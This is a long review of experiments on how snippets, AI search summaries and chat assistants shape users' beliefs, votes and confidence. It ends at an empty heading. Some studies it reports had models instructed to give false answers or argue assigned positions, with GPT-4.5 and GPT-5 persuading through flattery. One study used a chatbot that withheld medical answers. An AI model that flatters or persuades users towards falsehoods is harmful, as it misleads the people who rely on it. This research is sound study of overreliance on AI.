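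But the page without a snippet was a poor alternative, since half of its results were wrong by design. People can do much better with ordinary searching. In *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, the share of people who answered health questions correctly rose from 61.2% to 82.0% after they searched the web. Only 4.7% went from a right answer to a wrong one. The two experiments used different questions, so their results can't be compared directly, but a snippet may have to be right more than 78% of the time to improve on a good page of links.

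### Opinions on debated topics

A snippet can also influence people on questions that have no agreed answer. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, using three claims: that obesity is a disease, that intellectual property rights should exist, and that students should have to wear school uniforms. They accepted only people with mild views, who chose one of the middle three points on a seven-point scale of agreement. Each of the 182 participants saw one results page, with a snippet for or against the claim. The page as a whole had equal numbers of results on each side, and this time participants could open them.

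People who saw a snippet in favour of the claim moved 0.55 points towards it on average, and people who saw one against it moved 0.28 points away. The gap between the two groups was 0.83 points, or 0.70 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as a medium to large effect. Every participant saw a snippet, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of one snippet compared with a page that has none, which is probably about half as large. A typical participant's final view was still fairly mild.

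Participants also wrote their reasons, which one of the researchers sorted into seven kinds of argument, such as moral, economic and functional (about what works). Of the 99 who gave usable reasons and had not already used the snippet's kind of argument, 32 (32.3%) used it after seeing the page, compared with the 14.2% the researchers expected by chance.

The study's weak point is its chance figure, which is correct only if all seven kinds of argument are equally likely to come to mind. The researchers themselves call this a strong assumption. Someone asked about intellectual property may well think of money, whatever the snippet contains. Every page about a topic showed all four of its snippet passages, one in the box and three as ordinary results. The researchers could have made a fairer comparison by checking how often people used an argument when it appeared only in an ordinary result.

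Only 17.6% of participants clicked on anything, and about half of all clicks went to the page behind the snippet. Yet many had clearly thought about what they read. One wrote that the snippet "did not seem like it came from a reputable source", and others described an argument that was new to them. Participants who spent longer on the task were no less likely to adopt the snippet's kind of argument (38.0%, compared with 26.5% of quicker participants; the difference was not significant). Thinking about a one-sided answer may not help much if a person does not also read the other side. In 2023 Bink and colleagues suggested that search engines could show more than one answer to such questions, but did not test this.

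### Votes for unfamiliar candidates

The largest effects in this literature come from three experiments by Epstein and colleagues, with 1,736 American participants in total. The researchers chose Australian elections so that participants would have no preference. Average familiarity with the candidates, on a scale from 1 to 10, was about 2 for Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott (2010) and barely above 1 for Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten (2019). Participants read a short neutral biography of each candidate, said whom they would vote for, used a simulated search engine or voice assistant, and voted again.

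The paper's headline figures need some translation. Its "vote manipulation power" sounds like the share of people who changed their vote, but it is the relative increase in the number who chose the favoured candidate:

**vote shift = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before**

In a related paper, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024), 124 of 246 participants supported the favoured side before searching and 155 did afterwards. The published shift is 25.0%, which is the increase of 31 people divided by the 124 initial supporters, but a net 12.6% of all participants moved to that side. When a group starts out evenly divided, the net percentage of the whole group that moved is half the published figure.

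| What participants saw or heard | Published vote shift | Net movement per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| A biased box above balanced results | 38.6% | 19 |
| One biased spoken answer | 43.8% | 22 |
| Four biased spoken answers | 59.5% | 30 |
| Six biased spoken answers | 65.8% | 33 |

The measure is also unstable in small groups. Epstein and colleagues report a 300% shift among eight people who noticed bias in the spoken answers, which means the number of supporters rose from one to four or from two to eight. They warn that figures from such small groups are questionable.

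Even after this correction, one answer moved about a fifth of the participants. Its wording helps to explain the effect: the box in favour of Gillard began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate" and said that her opponent used bad language to criticise her. Such a snippet is possible, but it is far more one-sided than most of what audits have found.

The spoken answers came from an imitation of Alexa that the researchers called Dyslexa. They sounded more like news, but the researchers wrote them so that the candidates' names could be swapped. One group heard that Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and another group heard the reverse. An American who knows nothing else about the two men has some reason to prefer the one who wants closer ties with the United States. The experiment shows that people believed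 the assistant and voted accordingly, which is worrying if the answer is false but sensible if it is true.

The box about Gillard or Abbott contained little information of this kind. It changed votes without significantly changing how much participants liked or trusted the candidates. Some participants may have had no preference and used the box to decide. Those who saw the box also opened 3.5 of the balanced results on average, so votes shifted even though participants checked other sources in a way that real users seldom do.

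In the first experiment, by contrast, the box did not significantly increase the shift. The ordinary results already favoured one candidate, and the shift was 44.1% without a box and 48.7% with one. The box did reduce the number of results people opened by about a fifth. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the biased results had already persuaded most people who could be persuaded. If so, a misleading snippet matters most when the pages below it would have led readers to a different conclusion.

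In the second experiment, where the search results were balanced, votes shifted less among the 23 people who complained of bias (12.5%) than among the rest (44.4%). But only 5% of people who heard a single biased spoken answer mentioned bias, compared with 41% of those who heard six answers that all favoured the same candidate. When one of the six favoured the opponent, the figure fell to 7%, and votes still shifted by 50.0%.

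Epstein and colleagues calculate that biased answers could move more than 2.9 million votes in an American national election. They assume that 10% of 150 million voters are undecided and would react as their participants did. The real effect would probably be much smaller, because undecided Americans have usually heard much more about presidential candidates than these participants had about Bill Shorten.

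### A clear knowledge panel

Researchers have also tried to use a knowledge panel to counter misinformation. Ludolph, Allam and Schulz (2016), in *Manipulating Google’s Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing*, asked 279 people to research vaccination for ten minutes. The participants used a version of Google in which half the results came from anti-vaccination websites. Beside these results, some saw a knowledge panel with a fairly clear definition of vaccination from the World Health Organization. Others saw a Wikipedia definition full of unexplained terms such as "antigenic material", and the rest saw no definition.

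Afterwards everyone answered nine true-or-false questions. People with the clear panel scored 1.18 points higher on average than people with the difficult one (p = 0.01). They were also slightly less afraid of side effects and more critical of the websites they had visited. The questionnaire covered those websites as a group, so it is unclear whether these participants had become better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones or more sceptical of all of them.

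The result is weaker evidence for knowledge panels than it first appears. Ludolph and colleagues report a significant gain over the difficult panel but not over having no definition, so the difficult panel may have confused people as much as the clear one helped them. The two panels also differed in their source. Anyone who clicked through from the Wikipedia definition reached an article that discussed side effects and the public controversy, which might have raised the doubts the researchers then measured. Participants took no test before searching, so the researchers had to rely on random assignment to make the groups equally knowledgeable at the start.

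Participants rated the panels about equally useful, although they knew more after seeing the clear one. As with the AI search engines that Liu and colleagues tested, how useful an answer seemed was a poor guide to its quality. Some panels also carried a warning that the web contains false information about vaccination, but the warning had no significant effect overall.

The experiment did not include a panel with false information, so it does not show whether people would believe an error in a panel as readily as Bink's participants believed one in a snippet.

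### Attention, time and satisfaction

Eye-tracking helps explain why one box can outweigh nine other results. In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) recorded where 30 people looked while each answered 20 questions, such as what the largest cities in Australia are. Six people saw only ordinary results. Twelve saw a single answer above the results, and this answer was useful for half of the questions and useless for the other half. The other twelve saw a carousel of five answers, which they could click through one at a time.

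A useful answer took up about half of the time people spent looking at the results page, and even a useless one took up more than a third. An ordinary result in first place took up 31%.

| Page | Total time per question | Time on the pages people opened | Questions answered without a click | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 104 seconds | 85 seconds | 1.7% | 4.3 |
| One useful answer | 86 seconds | 55 seconds | 14.2% | 4.5 |
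| One useless answer | 89 seconds | 60 seconds | 5.0% | 4.4 |
| Five answers, first useful | 82 seconds | 40 seconds | 12.5% | 4.6 |
| Five answers, first useless | 92 seconds | 50 seconds | 9.2% | 4.3 |

People finished sooner when a page had a useful answer, mostly because they spent less time on other websites. Wu and colleagues suggest that people sometimes trusted the box too much, since they clicked nothing in six searches when it held a useless answer, compared with two when there was no box. That difference is very thin evidence. The useless answers were also irrelevant rather than wrong, such as a warning about telephone scams for a question about the difference between Medicare and Medicaid. Participants could see that these answers did not help, and they moved on from them about three seconds sooner than from useful ones, but they could not spot a plausible wrong date in the same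 way.

Satisfaction varied slightly across the five kinds of page, but no two differed significantly. Participants' ratings of how well they had answered each question did not differ significantly either. The comparison with pages that had no answer is particularly uncertain because only six people saw those pages. The researchers appear to have treated the 120 searches by those six people as independent, although one slow reader would affect 20 of them. The 2022 snippet experiment had a similar but more serious mistake. Comparisons between useful and useless answers are more reliable because the same people saw both.

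On average, people looked at about four of the carousel's five answers, and in roughly half of the searches they went through all five in order. If the first answer was useless, they usually tried the others before turning to the ordinary results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that part of this may have been curiosity about an unfamiliar design. Their experiment shows that people will look at several answers if a search engine offers them, but it did not test whether this helps them reject a wrong one.

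### Who took part and what they were asked

In all of these experiments the researchers chose the subject, and participants had little reason to care about the answer. Someone about to pay for back treatment might read further than someone earning £1.88 to answer questions about four treatments. The amount of checking also depended heavily on the task. In Wu and colleagues' laboratory experiment, people told to find an answer opened at least one page in 86% of searches, even when the box had already given them a useful answer. In the 2023 experiment on opinions, fewer than one person in five opened anything. Pew's records of real searches are closer to the lower figure, so preventing participants from clicking, as the 2022 experiment did, may have been less artificial than it sounds.

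Search logs avoid the problem of assigned questions, but they do not record what users believe. In *The Role of Information Boxes in Search Engine Results for Symptom Searches*, Abroms and Yom-Tov (2022) analysed 28,552 searches that Bing users had made about common medical symptoms.

Most of the experiments were also weighted towards people who were easy to persuade. Both teams that studied opinions left out anyone likely to have a firm view, and the 2022 experiment used questions on which most people were unsure. Stronger views probably offer only partial protection. Even among the confident participants in 2022, 43% changed their answer after a snippet contradicted them. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), which used ordinary search results, one participant who strongly supported homework did not change their view,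 while another who strongly supported zoos became less sure.

This is a serious objection to applying the results to elections or vaccination, where many people have made up their minds, but it matters much less for simple facts. Hardly anyone who looks up when Bob Marley's home became a museum already has an opinion about the year, so the results for unsure participants better indicate what happens when the answer is wrong.

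The small number of topics is a bigger problem for estimating how often people accept wrong answers in general. The figure of 33 people who moved from right to wrong comes from four incorrect snippets, each seen by about 24 people. One unusually convincing snippet could have raised the total considerably. From the p-value, we can infer only that a similar group of people would probably react similarly to the same four snippets. Later work gives some reassurance, since *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) found that people also did worse on health questions after reading an incorrect AI Overview.

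All of the researchers measured beliefs within minutes of showing participants the answers. Epstein and colleagues expect that voters who saw the same bias for weeks would shift more than their participants did. That is plausible but untested, and it is just as possible that the effect of a single answer fades quickly. None of the teams reports following up with its participants, so nobody knows whether people persuaded by a snippet that melatonin does nothing for jet lag still believed it a week later.

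## Experiments with AI search summaries and chat assistants

Two of the researchers behind the 2022 snippet experiment later repeated it with an AI summary in place of the snippet. For *Can You Tell Me?*, they and two colleagues gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions from the original experiment, on antioxidants, melatonin or traction. Unlike the earlier participants, these people typed their own queries and could open the results. One group saw only a list of links. Another also saw an AI overview above the links, and the researchers instructed the model behind it to answer incorrectly whenever a query asked the medical question directly.

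With links alone, 66% of people answered correctly, compared with 43% of those who also had the overview. That gap of 23 percentage points is smaller than the 33-point gap in 2022 between people who saw an incorrect snippet and those who saw none, perhaps because people could now look further. The two groups were about equally confident, at 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. As with snippets, many people adopt a wrong answer from an AI summary at the top of the page and feel no less confident.

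The overview also reduced the share of people who opened at least one result, from 85% with links alone to 64%. Across the whole experiment, 62% of those who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who opened nothing, though people who open results may be more careful anyway. The links did not reliably lead people to the right answer either. About twice as many of their short descriptions gave only a "yes" as gave only a "no". This helps explain why 89% of people correctly answered that melatonin works, but only 33% correctly answered that traction doesn't.

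### Faster decisions and copied errors

In that experiment, links appeared below the wrong overview. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested an AI tool that gave a written answer with no links. They recruited 90 Americans in the spring of 2023 and asked them to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV had more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used the AI tool, which was built on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The tool could not refer back to earlier questions, so it was closer to a search box than to a chat.

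The AI tool cut the average time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the first four pairs, its users chose correctly 95% of the time and search users 92%, a difference that was not significant. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 93% of search users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI tool's users.

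Of the 51 people who used the AI tool, 27 got a wrong answer from it, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24, the 47% who chose correctly, had reworded the question or split it into parts and received correct information. All 51 accepted what the tool told them, right or wrong, and showed no sign of telling the two apart. In the snippet experiment of 2022, by comparison, about a third of participants still answered correctly after seeing an incorrect snippet. Few people know the cargo space of a 4Runner, and the AI tool's users saw nothing on the screen that contradicted the number.

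Their ratings did not indicate a problem. They found their results as reliable as search users found theirs, and rated the experience 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for ordinary search.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an AI tool and used colour to show some of them how probable each number in its answers was, according to the model. The tool this time ran on the older GPT-3 because it provided these probabilities. One group saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red and the rest in green, one saw only the red, and one saw plain text. On the pair where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

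The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people with colours who began by asking the tool to compare the two vehicles directly, 5 of 24 sent a useful follow-up query on the previous pair, where the model was right, and 15 of 31 did so on this one. Only two of the 19 people with plain text who asked this way sent one on either pair. But the researchers had arranged for a second query to succeed by giving the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the final pair. Even with this help, more than four in ten people with colours chose the wrong vehicle. A real assistant may repeat the same mistake when asked again.

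### One-sided summaries and opinions

AI summaries also shift opinions on disputed subjects, much as snippets do. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results, four on the benefits, four on the harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summary from the headlines and descriptions of the same twelve results, so it added no new information.

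Compared with no summary, a summary of the benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and a summary of the harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. The two groups differed by about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 in the 2023 experiment with one-sided snippets. Unlike that experiment, this one included pages without a summary, and relative to those pages the two summaries each contributed about half of the gap. The sample also matched the American population by age, sex and political affiliation, so the effect is not limited to people selected for their mild views.

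Summaries of harms also shifted what people intended to consume and their support for policies by about a third of a point each. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant, so these results do not establish that summaries of harms are more persuasive.

The researchers placed half of the summaries above the results and half among them. Summaries above the results changed attitudes more, but did not have a significantly larger effect on intentions or policy views. Based on the published averages, a summary of benefits moved attitudes by roughly 0.45 points at the top of the page and 0.30 in the middle, while a summary of harms moved them by roughly 0.53 at the top and 0.27 in the middle. Summaries in the middle therefore had between half and two thirds of the effect on attitudes that those at the top had. In Agarwal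 and Sen's field experiment, by contrast, overviews lower on the page did not affect clicks, so click records may miss some of summaries' influence.

The summary of benefits changed attitudes more among people who said they knew little about the subject and among those who generally trusted AI. It had no clear effect on people who scored below about 3.4 on the six-point trust scale. The summary of harms changed attitudes regardless of trust or familiarity. These patterns are tentative because the researchers asked about trust and familiarity only after showing the page, and a convincing summary may have made people feel better informed or more positive about AI.

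*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of order from that of layout by showing information in stages, with nothing to click. The 278 participants read an Amazon product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and finally whichever they had not yet seen. They rated the product after each stage. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews.

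This suggests that a summary influences people partly because they see it first, and that reading the sources can still change their minds. Few searchers read the sources, however. Participants also consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. This is another reason to be wary of surveys in which people report how much they rely on AI summaries.

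### How people judge whether a model is right

A model's calculations contain some information about when it is likely to be wrong, as the coloured numbers showed. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches a reader of ordinary text. The 301 participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities, hidden from participants, that the model had assigned to its answers.

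They measured calibration by grouping answers according to confidence:

**calibration error = average gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the number of answers in the group**

Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 40 answers a 60% chance. If 55% of the first group and 50% of the second are right, the gaps are 35 and 10 points, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 10 = 25 points. For all three models in the study, the participants' error was much larger than the model's. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated how often the answers were right.

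The researchers measured discrimination by how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 75% and 78%, and people reading their explanations scored between 59% and 60%.

The overconfidence partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. A person whose expectations came from everyday use, where the answers are usually better, would look overconfident on such a set. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since someone who expected too much of the answers in general could still rate the right ones higher.

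When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time. Doubting the model did not help people who didn't know enough to choose a better answer.

A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses used about nine words to give only the answer and how sure the model was. People were most confident after long explanations and least confident after the bare statements, even though the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none). Chat responses can run to several paragraphs,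 so chat assistants have more scope than snippets to raise confidence this way. Explanations whose wording matched the model's own confidence improved both calibration and discrimination.

The models in this study are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. The study's findings about readers may still hold, because they depend on what people can infer from fluent text. Not every study finds that AI summaries make people more confident. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and Frommholz, 2026) found only a non-significant increase in confidence among users of a social science search engine, but it had 30 participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

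### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people would answer at all, whereas the snippet experiments recorded which answer people gave. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that few websites describe, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of those details wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

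In the first experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask for it declined 6%. In a repeat with stored AI answers, the corresponding rates were 44% and 3%. A third experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without advice and 76 with it.

The last experiment most resembles an AI search summary because the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it. The researchers also paid half of the participants ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. The last column of this table can be calculated from the other two.

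| Share of questions | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice shown | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No advice, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Advice shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

People were slightly more careful with the advice when money was at stake. At these rates, a typical participant with advice would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, while one without advice would lose about four cents. In the previous experiment, where people had to request the advice, the number of requests fell from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six when money was at stake.

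The drop in "I don't know" responses may have been sensible delegation to a tool that participants believed was reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues reject this explanation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. They stood to win or lose ten cents, so answering paid whenever they were more than 50% sure, and a person who had found AI assistants reliable might reasonably be that sure. On this view, the participants' mistake was to assume that an assistant that is good at most questions would also know about an obscure film prop.

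The drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, 27.5% of answers were right without advice and 9.2% with it when no money was at stake. So the advice filled gaps in people's knowledge and also replaced answers they would otherwise have got right, by memory or guesswork.

Participants saw a brief written answer, so the result does not depend on conversation, and a wrong featured snippet might well have had the same effect. The researchers have not tested advice that is usually right, which is the more common case. They found that several leading models often answered most of these questions correctly. With such a model, the same reluctance to say "I don't know" would have led to many more right answers, along with some false beliefs that people would otherwise have avoided.

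### Advisors with a record of being right or wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether people learn how far to trust an assistant they use repeatedly. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

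The advisor built a track record in the first four discussions by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Some participants learned the correct answer after every discussion, which the researchers call feedback.

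| Share who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth discussion | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure participants, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident participants, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident participants, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
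| Experiment 3: written hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3: written hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4: AI advisor, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: human advisor, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

People learned to follow the better advisor more when they received feedback, but four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference without it. In the third experiment, more people followed the advisor that was never right (48%) than the one that was always right (38%), but the gap could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer bad advice.

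In the third experiment, the 67% and 21% are the shares of participants who abandoned a correct answer after the advisor argued for a wrong one. The researchers chose a final question that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, 95% on average. The assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67% to switch, compared with 21% for the assistant with the worst record. Feedback taught people which advisor was better, but it also made them more likely to be misled when that advisor was wrong.

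Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and people lose it rather than gain it. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first discussion switched to its answer, which left little room for trust to grow. The third experiment fits this conclusion less well. Without feedback, 44% of people followed the AI in the final discussion. Feedback raised that figure by 23 percentage points when the AI had been right and lowered it by 23 points when the AI had been wrong. People who were already sure of their own answer seem to have gained trust as readily as they lost it.

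Participants learned poorly even with feedback. When a question has only two options, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite answer. In the first experiment, 61% of participants still adopted an advisor's answer after it had been wrong four times in a row, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Participants were unsure of their own answers, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched anyway.

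The written hints in the third experiment, which consisted only of "The correct answer is" followed by one of the options, are the nearest equivalent to a snippet or a spoken answer. Overall, 42% of people adopted the AI's answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. But feedback also affected how often people followed hints, and the researchers found no significant difference in the size of this effect between hints and conversations. People do not seem to need a conversation to learn from a track record, so the result probably also applies to search engines and voice assistants.

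Human advisors persuaded fewer people than the AI did, and a good record barely helped them. They were other participants with no special knowledge, and the researchers had told them which answer to defend. Half of a typical human advisor's messages were under 57 characters, while the AI's messages were about four times as long and far more likely to include calculations. Even when defending the right answer, the human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. The experiment shows that people follow a fluent model more readily than a random stranger who may be bluffing, but it doesn't show that they would prefer the model to a doctor or a physics teacher.

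These percentages may differ from the rates in everyday use for other reasons too. The participants in the first three experiments were students with no money at stake, and an assistant instructed to defend a falsehood may be more persuasive than one that makes an unintentional error. Five short discussions are also weak evidence of what happens over months of use.

### Why people seldom learn that an answer was wrong

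Ordinary information seeking resembles the experiments without feedback. People mostly ask about things they do not know, so they have trouble noticing mistakes. The consequences of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. Outcomes also have many possible causes, so someone who follows an assistant's advice on a job application and is rejected cannot tell whether the advice was to blame. Many errors, such as telling a tourist that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, have no consequences that would expose them.

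A results page gives users some weak feedback, because a competing answer may appear below the snippet, but a chat response appears without other answers to compare it with.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about short YouTube videos. Some could watch the videos or ask an AI assistant about them. For part of this group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave false answers in the third. In that round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video were right about 20% of the time. Those who had watched it were right nearly as often as people with no assistant (their accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower). Both groups remained confident, averaging around 4.5 out of 5. The gap in accuracy is large, and the video would have shown anyone who watched it that the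 assistant was wrong, but more careful people may also have been more likely to watch.

People may also notice an advisor's mistake without trusting the advisor less. In the experiments without feedback, Jones and colleagues found that participants often resisted a false answer when they were confident of the right one, but then trusted the same advisor on the next question as much as other participants did. In the second experiment, participants said afterwards that the worse advisors had been wrong more often. The researchers suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

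### Follow-up questions, rebuttal and flattery

Users can question a chat assistant, which they cannot do with a snippet. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants asked a probing question in half of the conversations and openly disagreed in 31%. If questioning exposes flaws in false claims, it should help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

In the early discussions of the third experiment, among people without feedback who disagreed with the advisor, a conversation persuaded 81% when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints persuaded 25% and 32%, respectively. Only conversation persuaded more people when the AI was right, by 33 points. But it also led more people than hints did to accept wrong answers, because the AI had a reply to their objections.

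The advantage of truth over falsehood also depended on how confident people were in their original answer. Across all four experiments, participants who were 90% confident were about 17 points more likely to accept a correction than a falsehood, compared with about one point for those who were 50% confident. Someone who consults an assistant because they have no idea of the answer is therefore unlikely to gain much from questioning it. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring enjoyment of effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but those who rated their own expertise in the subject higher were not.

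An assistant can also withdraw a claim. Across conversations with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the AI abandoned its assigned position in 8% of those where the position was false, but in only one of 1,467 where it was true. When the AI gave way, only 8% of the people who had disagreed with it ended up adopting its original answer, compared with 71% when it did not. This safeguard was fragile, because all of the withdrawals came from GPT-4.5 and none from GPT-5, which had 702 conversations. Both models were instructed to persuade. An assistant without that instruction might admit errors more readily, or might abandon a correct answer because the user objects.

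Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When the AI's first message flattered participants, the odds that they would adopt its answer were about two and a half times as high. The researchers controlled for how participants opened the conversation but did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause. Flattery is clearly not essential. GPT-5 used it in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on comparable questions, yet 90% of people followed GPT-5 in the last discussion when it had been right before.

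A third group in *Can You Tell Me?* saw the same wrong overview as the second, plus a chatbot that refused to answer the medical question and instead coached them in judging sources. Of this group, 52% answered correctly, compared with 43% of those who had the overview alone and 66% of those who had only links. The researchers say the group with the chatbot matched the group with only links, but its accuracy was 14 points lower, and the study was too small to establish whether the chatbot helped. Participants chatted for three minutes on average, usually before searching, and only 42% opened any result. Some wanted an answer, including one who told the chatbot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others said it had made them think.

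## Experiments with citations, hedges and warnings

Most aids for protecting people from wrong answers are simpler than coaching by a chatbot. They include links to sources, phrases like "I'm not sure, but", and warnings that AI can make mistakes. Such an aid improves discrimination if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. If it lowers both equally, people have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

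When most answers are right, even an aid that improves discrimination can leave people worse informed, because they have many more right answers to lose. If a question has only two possible answers, rejecting the right one means believing the wrong one, so the balance is:

**false beliefs avoided = share of answers that are wrong × fall in acceptance of wrong answers − share that are right × fall in acceptance of right answers**

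Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points and of right answers by 5. If half of the answers are wrong, the warning reduces errors (wrong answers accepted or right answers rejected) by a net 7.5 per 100 questions. If a tenth are wrong, it increases them by a net 2.5. Researchers often test aids on a system that is wrong half the time, which makes any aid that encourages suspicion look better than it would in everyday use.

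### Links and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each. Every question came with a response from a fictional assistant, Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses gave only the answer, in one sentence. Others added an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), three links to web pages, or both.

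| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When nothing was added to Theta's answers, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (only about half do). An answer counted as accepted if the participant's final answer matched Theta's, which includes people who would have given that answer anyway.

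Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Explanations raised acceptance of both, by 11 points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones. The larger rise for right answers looks like a slight improvement in people's ability to tell the two apart, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the increases.

The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. In the experiment, people with links alone gave the most correct answers, at 53%. But if the acceptance rates in the table held for an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would be correct on 74% of questions with both links and an explanation, 72% with an explanation alone and 69% with links alone. Links and an explanation together would do better than links alone if the assistant was right more than 57% of the time. Removing explanations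 from an accurate assistant to prevent overreliance would therefore probably leave its users worse informed.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Even so, when Theta was wrong, people who opened a link accepted its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who left the links unopened and about 80% when there were no links. Some of this difference may arise because people who open links are more careful anyway. In everyday use, cited pages often don't address the claim, so opening them would probably help less.

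People checked more when a researcher was watching. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT over a video call while thinking aloud, and they looked at sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT gave any. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant believed its answer until a source showed that it was wrong.

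Explanations can also expose an error by contradicting themselves, as three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. That reduction is useful, but it rests on only three questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not test whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept correct answers.

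### Broken links and flagged claims

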